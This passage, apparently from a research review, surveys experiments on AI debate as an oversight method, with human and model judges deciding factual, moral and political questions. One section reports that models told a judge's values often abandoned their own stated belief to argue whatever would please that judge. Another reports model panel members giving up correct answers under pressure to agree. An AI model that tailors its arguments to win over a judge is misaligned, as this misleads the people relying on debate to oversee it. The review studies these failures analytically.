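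The study's design probably exaggerates debate's advantage over consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and perhaps better at weighing arguments, though their accuracy before the sessions was only slightly higher. The rise in accuracy during debates is more reliable evidence than the gap between debate and consultancy.

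In this first version, only model judges assessed claims about climate change. The later conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges for these claims and reports that debate had a 4–10% advantage over consultancy across COVID-19 and climate change. The advantage on COVID-19 claims was 10 points, so the advantage on climate claims was presumably closer to 4.

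Rahman and colleagues also used persona judges, which were GPT-4o given the age, politics, COVID-19 beliefs and other details of a person from the human experiment. These judges were right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters had access to the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. The human judges were right in 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona in 69.8%. Rahman and colleagues see this as a sign that persona judges could help supervise advanced AI.

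For disagreement between people, a persona judge's agreement with the person it imitates matters more. After debates, the two reached the same verdict 66.1% of the time, slightly less often than people and GPT-4o with no persona (67.9%). Two judges with accuracies of 70.1% and 78.5% whose errors were unrelated would agree about 61% of the time, because both are usually right. The personas therefore did little to reproduce individual people's verdicts. A developer who replaced a divided human panel with persona judges might get more accurate verdicts but no longer see the disagreement the panel was useful for showing.

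### Beliefs about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues wanted judges whose beliefs were weaker. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and images of black holes. Each judge first chose between a true and a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. The judge then chose between two specific statements that fitted those beliefs, in this example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it paid for research and gave up.

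Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the specific statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, and the judge chose again. The five versions of the experiment had 507 participants in total. Each judged only one session, so nobody carried practice from one format to another.

Among the 92 people who judged an ordinary debate, accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%), but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

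The debate judges' initial accuracy was unusually low, so some of their improvement might have been regression to the mean. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because most of the judges who switched moved to the right statement. In debate, 19 of the 54 judges who began with the wrong statement switched to the right one (35%), while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right one abandoned it (11%). In consultancy, judges abandoned the right statement about as often as the wrong one (44% and 41%).

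Judges who began with the false general belief improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4% accuracy, while the others went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was statistically significant, since each group had fewer than 50 people. Across both groups, 53 of 92 final verdicts were correct. Someone tossing a coin would get at least that many right about 9% of the time, so debate raised the judges' overall accuracy from below chance to a level not clearly above it.

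In another version, 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. Because this is close to the 57.6% in the ordinary debates, Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. But the uncertainty in that comparison runs from about 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is too wide to establish whether it does.

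Model judges gave mixed results. Without any assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not a significant change, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B's fell significantly, from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold a true or false general belief, debate significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the other three commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate with the true belief and slightly less accurate with the false one, so it may have relied mainly on the debater whose position matched its assigned belief.

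### Panels that start out divided

Carro and colleagues also tested three ways of using more than one judge. In the first, they took 216 people who had already judged the same debates, grouped them into 72 panels of three, and counted their votes, so these judges never spoke to one another. In the other two, people discussed the debate in an online chat, either with a few other people or with two language models that supplied arguments.

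| Procedure | Before debate | After debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Deliberation among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Deliberation with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the gains from voting were significant (p = 0.028 for both methods). Individual judges' accuracy had already risen by 13 points, and voting magnified that improvement, as the jury theorem predicts when judges go from mostly wrong to mostly right. Weighting votes by confidence gave the highest accuracy, but it got only two more panels right than a plain majority did (47 of 72, compared with 45).

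Carro and colleagues found that the makeup of a panel mattered more than how its votes were counted. After the debate, panels on which most members had started with the true general belief reached the right verdict 83.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% for panels on which most had started with the false one. The debate helped both kinds of panel, but their starting beliefs still explained most of the difference in accuracy.

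Deliberation did not measurably improve accuracy in either version. Among people who started with the false belief, accuracy was 48.0% both before and after they deliberated with other people, but their average confidence rose from 63 to 68. So a developer who treats judges' confidence as a sign of accuracy should probably record it before the judges talk to one another.

The experiments with model panels show more clearly how discussion can go wrong. Carro and colleagues built panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They gave some copies the true belief and the rest the false one, so that one side had a majority of one. Neither kind of voting significantly improved accuracy, and larger panels did no better than smaller ones. Making three judges agree on a verdict significantly reduced accuracy, from 49.0% to 44.0%.

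Judges in the minority changed their answers more often than judges in the majority. In panels of three that did not have to agree, the rates were 25.1% and 8.2%. When the panel had to agree, they were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minority judges who were correct also changed their answers more often than those who were mistaken. In panels of seven, 16.5% of correct minority judges abandoned their answer, while 8.6% of mistaken ones corrected theirs.

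Diverse panels, which mixed five models and gave each judge its own demographic persona, behaved differently. With seven judges, deliberation significantly improved accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority now changed their minds more often when they were wrong (27.8%) than when they were right (11.1%). With three judges, the differences were in the same direction but not significant. The experiment varied the models and personas together, so it can't separate their effects. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in diverse panels.

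These results complicate the case for requiring unanimity among judges with different values. A minority can block a verdict only if it holds out, and more than half of the minority judges in these model panels dropped their objection when the panel had to agree. On a factual question, the right answer gives some standard for deciding whether that was a mistake. If the minority had objected because it ranked liberty above life, giving in would only have made the panel look united. Collecting separate votes before any discussion would record the minority's objection. But people may be less likely to give in than copies of one model. In the human deliberations, only about one person in ten changed their answer, though nobody required those groups to agree.

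### Evaluators who trust the model

Judges may also start with a belief about the AI itself. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied evaluators who knew that a model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs, could lead these evaluators to defend whatever the model had told them.

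Recchia and colleagues first reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model could alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy works while people know things that the model does not, so it should stop working as models improve. The evidence is suggestive at best, because harder questions could also lead to both longer conversations and more errors. The pattern did not appear for questions about a long text.

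Recchia and colleagues ran two new experiments. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, with help from a model. The model's own answer was right for three of the four. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a very short debate. Overall, participants were right 71% of the time, significantly less than the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting the model's answer. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. It did help when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

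The second experiment gave people much more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong and even when each correct verdict earned them $15.

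Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that people who found support for any part of the model's answer may have become more confident in all of it. This is plausible, but everyone in the main experiment saw the model's answer, so the design does not isolate the effect of seeing it. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without any AI answer also reached 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 others, though ten people are too few to support a strong conclusion. In the published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia and colleagues say that their negative results apply to the simple methods they tested and reveal little about scalable oversight in general.

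The finding still matters for debate because judges in a real system will often know or guess which answer the model favours, and so would start out leaning towards one debater. They could lean more strongly if they also know which answer the model's developer hopes for, as when the question is whether the model is safe to release.

### Why the results differ

The three groups of researchers seem to disagree about whether hearing both sides helps, but much of the conflict comes from comparing it with different advisers. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues used a consultant who was right half the time, so a judge who always believed it would do no better than chance. Recchia and colleagues used a model that was right three times out of four, so a judge who always believed it would do well and be harder to beat. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published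 test in which any oversight method had helped human judges do better than an up-to-date model that simply argued for its own answer.

The same difference explains an apparent conflict about calibration. Hearing both sides improved the Brier score in Rahman and colleagues' debates but was associated with a worse score in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues (0.376 compared with 0.329). Seeing an argument against a usually reliable model makes people doubt it, which harms their judgments more often than it improves them. That doubt could still be useful to a developer if the model's rare wrong answers are the dangerous ones.

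The results for model judges are harder to reconcile. Rahman and colleagues' persona judges did better than people, while most of the judges to whom Carro and colleagues assigned beliefs ended with an accuracy between 50% and 61%. Carro and colleagues assigned stronger beliefs, each pointing directly to one of the two answers, so half of their judges began with an instruction that favoured the wrong one. The beliefs of Rahman and colleagues' personas were less directly tied to the answers, so a persona who thinks masks are useless could still correctly judge a claim about antibodies.

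Model judges may also be able to answer correctly without a debate. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, model judges with no assigned belief were right about 80% of the time before they read any debate. A model judge's accuracy after a debate is therefore weak evidence of whether the debate helped, unless we also know its accuracy beforehand.

The human groups differed in a similar way. Carro and colleagues' judges started far behind because of the false general belief, with 20.0% correct before the debate. Rahman and colleagues' sceptics disagreed with mainstream judges about vaccines and masks in general, but their accuracy on the particular claims under debate started only two points lower. Only Carro and colleagues' experiment therefore shows how debate works on people whose starting belief led them to the wrong answer.

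### Factual beliefs as a stand-in for values

Of all these judges, the COVID-19 sceptics come closest to people with different values, because beliefs about masks and vaccines often go with views about liberty and the role of government. Few people's values depend on whether astronomers have confirmed planets around other stars, and trust in a model is not a ranking of values.

Judges' factual beliefs are different from how they rank values. Consider a proposal to require masks on buses. The argument for it is that it would save lives. One objection is that people should decide for themselves, and another is that masks don't reduce infections. A judge who puts life first but believes masks don't work would reject the argument for the requirement, and so would a judge who believes masks work but puts liberty first. Good evidence that masks work would change only the first judge's mind. Rahman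 and colleagues' survey would class the second judge's belief about masks as mainstream.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has long argued that people's values shape what they believe about facts. His research places Americans on two scales, from hierarchy to equality and from individualism to community, and uses those positions to predict how dangerous they think climate change is. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) found that values divided people more on climate risk when they knew more science and were better with numbers.

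Kahan's explanation is that one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but can lead friends and colleagues to stop trusting that person. People therefore benefit from defending their group's view, and those who reason well are better at it. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues gave people a table of results that was easy to misread. Numerate people did well when the table was about a skin cream, but when it was about banning concealed handguns, their skill helped them mainly if the correct reading suited their politics.

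Critics question the explanation more than the pattern. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that people's politics correlate with their prior beliefs. Someone who already had reasons to think that handgun bans fail might sensibly check a table suggesting that they work more carefully, whatever their friends think. Druckman and McGrath (2019) similarly argue in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* that people who sincerely want the truth but trust different sources can respond to new evidence much as people defending an identity would.

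The debate experiments fit the critics' view a little better. Sceptics in Rahman and colleagues' debates moved towards the right answer as much as mainstream judges did, which would be surprising if they were mainly protecting their group's position. But the test was mild, because many of the claims, such as that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, threaten nobody's group. A better test would be whether judges still update when all the claims are awkward for their side.

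If values do shape factual beliefs, the model of one judge for each ranking is too simple, because it keeps factual beliefs the same across judges. A judge who puts liberty first might also be more easily convinced than other judges that masks are useless. Part of the apparent conflict of values would then be a factual dispute about masks, which a debate could settle. The rule that facts outrank every value would still describe how people should reason, but not how they actually do.

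It would also weaken the idea of grouping judges by ranking and taking a majority vote within each group. If people who put liberty first tend to share a mistaken belief about masks, adding more of them to the group will not correct it. Similarly, panels with a mistaken majority in Carro and colleagues' experiment were usually still wrong after the debate.

A possible remedy is to follow Bench-Capon's advice and settle the facts first. A panel with mixed values could settle them, and the judges who share each ranking of values could then say what follows from those facts. *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, a 2019 study by Becker, Porter and Centola that Carro and colleagues cite, gives some support for the first step. It found that social influence made people's judgments more accurate and less polarised despite their political biases. Nobody seems to have tried the second step with AI debates.

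An experiment could separate factual disagreement from differences in ranking by asking each judge, before and after a debate, whether masks work, whether life or liberty matters more, and whether the city should require masks. The answers would show whether judges who change their minds about whether masks work also change their verdicts.

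## Experiments on moral and political questions with no agreed answer

Rahman and colleagues could count how often their judges were right because experts had already checked every claim. Researchers who test AI debate on questions with no agreed answer have to measure something other than accuracy, since no expert can check whether someone was wrong to dislike a Valentine's gift, or whether saving four patients justifies paralysing a fifth.

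### What researchers measure instead

The studies use five main substitutes, and a high score on any of them has at least two possible explanations.

| Measure | What researchers count | What a high score could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | how often a debater wins | a better case, or a judge who already agreed |
| Consistency | how often a judge picks the same side in repeated debates | a firm ranking of values, or indifference to the arguments |
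| Stance-taking | how often a model picks a side instead of calling a tie | bias, or a reasonable decision on a hard question |
| Change of verdict | how often participants change their answers | persuasion, or conformity |
| Values expressed | which values a text appeals to | the real grounds for a verdict, or decoration |

When judges change their minds after a debate, the arguments may have informed them or manipulated them. On factual questions, the known answer helps to tell which. If most of the judges who change their minds move from the wrong answer to the right one, as people did in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the arguments probably helped them. On a moral question with no agreed answer, the same number of changes could mean either.

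A more direct test would be to ask judges whether they still stood by their verdicts after more time and information. That is closer to the reflective equilibrium that Irving and Askell aimed for. None of the four main studies on such questions does this, and none has a person decide who won a debate.

### Choosing a side to suit the judge

Most experiments treat a debater as lying if it defends the wrong answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) object that a debater that believes the wrong answer isn't lying and may argue as well as an honest opponent. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, they therefore compared models that argued for their own view of a question with models that argued against it.

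Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions, mostly short moral dilemmas. One was whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and the researchers treated each model's most common answer as its prior belief. They then paraphrased the questions and dropped every question on which any model's answer changed, leaving 145.

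A "belief" in this sense is only a stable answer, but the answers were very stable. The models averaged between 0.011 and 0.021 on a scale where 0 means a model always gives the same answer and about 1.10 means it spreads its answers evenly over three options. Some of the "dilemmas" are questions on which people hardly disagree, such as whether a judge should take a bribe to free a defendant.

For each question, Carro and colleagues wrote a description of a judge who would probably reject the model's belief. When a model ranked duty above retribution, for example, they described a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. They gave the model this description and the goal of winning, then let it choose which side to defend.

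When the prompt described the judge, the models often abandoned their own belief for the side that suited the judge. They rarely did so without the description, and the difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy. It was also the obvious way to follow the instructions, and a human debater told to win would probably choose the same way. But debate training also rewards winning, so it encourages the same behavior when debaters have information about the judge's values and can choose their answers. The experiment doesn't show whether telling judges what they want to hear wins debates, because the actual judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was not given the description and was told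 to be objective.

The study also compared simultaneous and sequential debates. In simultaneous debates, both sides write each turn without seeing what the other is writing. In sequential debates, the second speaker reads the first speaker's latest statement before replying and has the last word. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, including reruns with the order reversed, so a second speaker with no advantage would win about 145. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76% of the debates.

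In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, the debaters take turns. On a question of values, the verdict could therefore depend partly on who spoke last, and not only on how the judge ranks values. Running each debate in both orders would show when this happens.

### Did sincerity help the debaters?

Carro and colleagues rated the debaters with the Elo system used in chess, in which a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time. In simultaneous debates, the overall ratings ran from +110.7 for o3 to −88.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Every model had a higher rating when arguing for its own belief than when arguing against it. Carro and colleagues conclude that this supports the central claim of debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

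The design can't rule out another explanation. Each question has only two sides, so when one debater argues for its own belief and the other argues against its own, both models must favour the side that the sincere debater is defending. The judge is also a language model and may well favour that side too. If so, the sincere debater wins because its position is popular among models, not because it is sincere.

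The judge's behaviour fits this explanation. It chose the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time in simultaneous debates and 85.9% in sequential ones, regardless of who was arguing. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

It would also explain the strangest result from Carro and colleagues, who find it paradoxical that the better arguments lost more often. They gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments that one model had written on the same question, one for its own belief and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5 more often chose the argument against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). The arguments for the model's own belief were less aggressive in about 54% of comparisons. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments,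 though they doubt that what is known about human liars applies to AI.

If the judge leaned towards one side from the start, there is no paradox, because the debater on the other side could write the better argument and still lose. Measuring the judge's view before the debate would help to show whether this happened, and Carro and colleagues recommend it for future work.

### Balanced answers and one-sided verdicts

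In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) used about 900 questions on which people are known to disagree. The questions came from ten datasets and covered moral dilemmas, political controversies, social norms, matters of taste, unsolved scientific problems, disputed causes and ambiguous language. Where a dataset recorded many people's answers to each question, the team generally kept only questions on which no answer had more than 70% support. For other datasets, they relied on the dataset's creators or on their own judgement. The list includes whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, and the team admits that people may disagree about which questions belong on it.

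They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in three roles and measured how often each model stayed neutral:

- When answering a question, a model was neutral if it called the question debatable or accepted both answers.
- When judging two written answers, it was neutral if it declared a tie or, in another version, gave both the same score out of ten.
- In a debate, two copies of a model argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the result was neutral if a third copy declared a tie.

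The models were most neutral when they answered questions themselves. All of them were much less neutral on every dataset when they judged between two answers. Debates also made them less neutral on nearly every kind of question. However, two Llama models called more ties after debates about ambiguous language, and the smaller one also did so after debates about social norms.

Part of the explanation may be that the roles involve different judgments. A model can call a question debatable without comparing any answers, but to declare a tie it has to find two pieces of writing equally good, and they rarely are. Radharapu and colleagues found that reasoning and presentation affected the judges' scores. When they replaced the written answers with single words such as "yes" and "no", GPT-4o gave both sides very low scores and became extremely neutral, because it had almost nothing to compare.

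But the quality of the writing can't explain everything, because the share of ties hardly moved when Radharapu and colleagues kept the judge and changed the debaters. They conclude that the judge's stance is probably built in. The judges also seemed to follow patterns, such as preferring to save more lives in moral dilemmas, answering "no" when scientific results were mixed, and relying on constitutional precedent in American political disputes. These patterns are more like those of a single judge with a fairly settled outlook than those of a divided public.

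Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that neutrality is not always desirable. A judge who values life most should pick a winner when a dispute sets life against property. For a panel, whether model judges disagree as often as the people they replace matters more than neutrality. On the datasets with recorded human answers, the model judges with the most consistent verdicts matched the distribution of human answers least closely.

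Suppose 60% of people favour one side of a debate. If a model judge always votes for that side, sampling it eight times, as Kenton and colleagues did, gives that side's debater a reward of 1 instead of the 0.6 that would match people's views. If the judge always declares a tie and the two sides share the reward, that debater gets 0.5. Neither judge reproduces the split, and a developer who saw only the first judge's verdicts would think the question was settled.

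### How the order of speaking changes verdicts

Models can also argue with one another until they agree. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tested this on 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask who was at fault in a quarrel, choosing the posts on which commenters disagreed most. The models could blame the post's author, the other people, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

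The models in these debates act as both advocates and jurors, with no separate judge, and they may change sides. The experiment therefore resembles a jury's deliberation more than the game that Irving and colleagues proposed.

In the synchronous format, two models gave their verdicts at the same time, read each other's reasons and then gave verdicts again, for up to four rounds.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Never agreed | Changed their first verdict |
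|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict. It was also the most lenient of the three models, clearing the author in 79–85% of its first verdicts, compared with about 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini. When a model this inflexible reaches agreement with a more flexible one, the joint verdict will usually be the inflexible model's.

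In the round-robin format, the models spoke in turn, and each saw the verdicts already given in that round. Here GPT-4.1 seemed to follow the verdicts given before its own. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, but only about 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate inertia, the tendency to repeat one's own last verdict, from conformity, the tendency to copy verdicts that others have just given. GPT-4.1's odds of giving a verdict were 8.31 times as high if it had given the same verdict in the previous round, compared with 4.39 times for Claude and 2.76 times for Gemini. Each time another model had given a verdict earlier in the same round, GPT-4.1's odds of choosing that verdict rose by a factor of 9.20 and Gemini's by a factor of 5.21, while Claude's barely changed (a factor of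 1.03).

GPT-4.1's two patterns may have a common cause. In both formats it tended to keep the first verdict it saw, which was its own when it answered independently and another model's when it answered second. If that explains both patterns, its agreement with Claude shows little about which argument was better. This is another reason to collect each judge's verdict before any judge sees another's.

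When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to value agreement as much as correctness, the models changed their verdicts more often but didn't agree more often. When told to convince their opponent, the models both changed their verdicts and agreed less often. GPT-4.1 was still less flexible than the other two models when asked to value agreement. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, and newer models with longer reasoning may behave differently.

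### Which values the models mentioned

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each message with up to five of 48 values. GPT-4.1 more often mentioned personal autonomy, consent and honest communication, while Claude and Gemini more often mentioned empathy and constructive dialogue. After changing its verdict, a model often mentioned values that only its opponent had mentioned before. For example, Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's language of personal liberty.

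To compare two messages, Sachdeva and van Nuenen divided the number of values they shared by the number that appeared in either. If each message has five values and they share three, the score is 3/7, or 0.43. This score rose by 30–60% in debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, compared with 6–17% in debates that never reached agreement.

The models may have persuaded each other about what mattered, or a model that had already switched to blaming the author may have adopted its opponent's reasons to justify the new verdict. The experiment gives some support to the second reading, because telling the models to emphasise empathy made them mention it 20–40% more but left the course of the debates largely the same. So a developer who infers a judge's ranking from the values in the judge's explanation may learn only how the judge likes to explain verdicts.

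### Detecting values in a transcript

Value-based argumentation requires identifying the value each argument promotes, which someone usually has to infer because speakers rarely state it. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, the October 2026 study of AI-generated debates, does this with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is care for the people close to oneself, and universalism is concern for everyone and for nature.

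The method has four steps:

1. A model copies out the passages of each speech that give reasons and pairs each with the claim its side is defending.
2. Another model scores each pair from 0 to 1 on every one of the ten values, several times over, and the program averages the scores.
3. Dividing each score by the total turns the ten scores into shares that add up to 1.
4. Averaging these shares gives a mixture of values for each speech, each side and the whole debate.

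The study uses entropy, H = −Σ P(v) log P(v), to measure how widely a speech's mixture of values is spread, where P(v) is the share of value v. Entropy is zero if a speech appeals to only one value. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 for an even split between two values and 2.30 for an even split among all ten. Drift compares the mixture in a side's first speech with that in its last, and is zero if they are identical. Stability is close to 1 if the mixture changes little from one speech to the next.

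The human debates came from Chinese debating competitions, one for each of 60 topics. Five AI systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 3.6 Sonnet, produced debates of similar length on the same topics.

| Measure | Human debates | AI debates |
|---|---|---|
| Values with at least a 5% share of the debate | 4.9 | 5.4–5.6 |
| Entropy of a single speech | 1.25 | 1.47–1.55 |
| Entropy of the whole debate | 1.65 | 1.71–1.76 |
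| Stability | 0.83 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Drift | 0.21 | 0.05–0.22 |

Human and AI debaters differ most clearly within single speeches, where the AI systems appeal to a wider range of values. The appeals in an AI speech are spread about as widely as an even mix of 4.5 values, compared with about 3.5 for a human speech. On whether love is a necessity for humanity, the human speakers repeatedly appealed to dignity and care, while an AI system also appealed to pleasure, stability, personal growth and free choice. Over a whole debate the difference nearly disappears, and for GPT-5.4 it isn't significant.

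Three of the AI systems kept almost the same mixture from beginning to end, but GPT-5.4 and Claude 3.6 Sonnet drifted as much as the human speakers did, so drift does not distinguish people from AI.

The study also asked 120 current and former members of university debating teams to rate the debates without knowing who had produced them. They rated GPT-5.4's values as slightly clearer than the human speakers' (6.01 against 5.77 out of 7) but less focused (5.47 against 5.91). In direct comparisons that included a human debate, they chose the human debate as more focused 74% of the time.

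A speech that touches four or five values has something for judges with many different rankings. The debater might be honestly trying to cover what matters, or trying to win votes. The study doesn't show which, because nobody in it ranked values differently and the AI debaters had no judge to persuade.

### How reliable the labels are

For *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, three people labelled each sampled argument, and a value counted as present if at least two of them chose it. The model found 91% of these values, much better than the 65% found by asking GPT-4o directly, but about a quarter of the values it reported were ones that people had not found. The study doesn't report how often the three people agreed, so it's hard to know how much better any method could do. The model tends to find too many values, and if fluent AI prose encourages this error more than human speech does, part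 of the difference in entropy comes from the labelling.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared their model's labels with those of other labellers on the same messages. The overlap was 0.53 with a human, 0.53 and 0.55 with two other models, and only 0.64 with the same model run again with different settings. Two debaters who agreed on a verdict had an overlap of about 0.4 to 0.5. Different messages from debaters who agree are therefore nearly as similar as two labellings of a single message, which makes finer differences hard to detect.

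People also disagree about which value an argument promotes. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* reports experiments in which Argentine students read a version of the insulin case. In the second experiment, 94% said the objection about Carla's property promotes only property. But for the argument that the diabetic may take the insulin if she replaces it, 44% chose only life, 21% only property and 27% both. Bench-Capon treats this argument as promoting property.

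The form of the question also affected students' answers. In the first experiment, 11% of students said the argument from poverty promotes only the value of life, and most named no value. After the researchers simplified the answer form for the second experiment, 69% chose only life.

*Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021) is more optimistic, citing evidence that people tend to give the same or similar values to the same argument. The difference may come from the arguments used. People easily agree on an argument's value when the argument names it, as the property objection does, but agree much less when they have to infer it.

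Changing the value label on one argument can change the verdict. In the insulin case without the arguments about poverty, a judge who puts life first rejects Hal's justification, because the replacement argument is labeled as promoting property and so can't defeat the argument about the danger to Carla. If it were labeled as promoting life, it could defeat that argument, and the same judge would accept the justification. If each label had an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, the labels in a six-argument dispute would all be right only 26% of the time.

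Automatic labels therefore seem good enough for comparing averages over many debates, but not for deciding which arguments a particular judge should accept. It would be safer to make each debater name the value behind an argument and let the opponent challenge that label.

### Experiments that vary the judges' ranking

A short literature search found no experiment that shows judges the same AI debate, holds the facts fixed and varies only how the judges rank values. Three studies come close in different ways.

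Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, gave language models 500 invented personas and had them argue about 131 dilemmas on which people disagreed. Political ideology and personality affected their verdicts most. Authoritarian-right personas put the most blame on the person who wrote the dilemma, and libertarian-left personas put the least. Conservative personas gave more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberal ones to care and fairness. But each persona combined an ideology with an age, gender, country, class and personality, so the study never varied values alone. Only the debaters had personas, and no separate judge gave a verdict.

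*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a system in which a separate model judges the debate, scoring each side on logic and ethics. Researchers can change the ethical system the judge applies and the weight ethics carries while keeping everything else the same. This is nearly the right design for a model judge, but changing the weight on ethics can alter a verdict through arithmetic alone. A result from one model following instructions would also still need checking against people who hold different rankings, since Rahman and colleagues' persona judges matched the verdicts of the people they imitated only about two thirds of the time.

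The insulin experiments used real people and a fixed set of arguments. In the first, 64 students said which value mattered more in the case, which arguments defeated which, and which arguments won. The researchers tested how well several theories predicted each student's choices. Bench-Capon's theory was right about 69.6% of the time, Dung's theory, which doesn't include values, about 66.4%, and a rule based only on whether the student preferred the argument's value about 71.9%. The differences are too small to favour any of them.

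None of these figures is impressive. Most students accepted the arguments from saving a life and from replacing the insulin, and most rejected the other two. Predicting this pattern for every student would have been right about 75% of the time, without using anyone's values. The rankings could make little difference because hardly anyone put property first. Among the 86% of students who chose one of the six most popular combinations of arguments, only about four people ranked it first.

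In the second experiment, 19 of the 62 students added an argument or comment of their own when asked whether anything important was missing. Several pointed out that Carla's life could be in danger too, which is the argument that changes the result in Bench-Capon's version. Judges who read the same transcript may therefore weigh different sets of arguments, so two of them could reach opposite verdicts even if they ranked life and property the same way.

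These experiments had no AI debaters, and the researchers recorded the students' rankings instead of recruiting people with opposed ones. Researchers could fill these gaps with an experiment that uses the flood wall debate. They would recruit some people who rank life first, liberty second and property last, and others who rank them in the reverse order. They would ask everyone whether they accept the stated facts and whether they can think of other arguments. They would also need several judges with each ranking to measure how often people with the same ranking disagree.

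Such an experiment could test a prediction of the formal model. If the supporter of the wall mentions only drownings, the two groups should split. If the supporter mentions both drownings and damage to homes, both groups should accept the wall and both arguments. In the insulin experiments, however, the students tended to accept only arguments for values they already favoured. If that pattern held here, both groups would still support the wall, but the people who put life first would reject the argument about homes.
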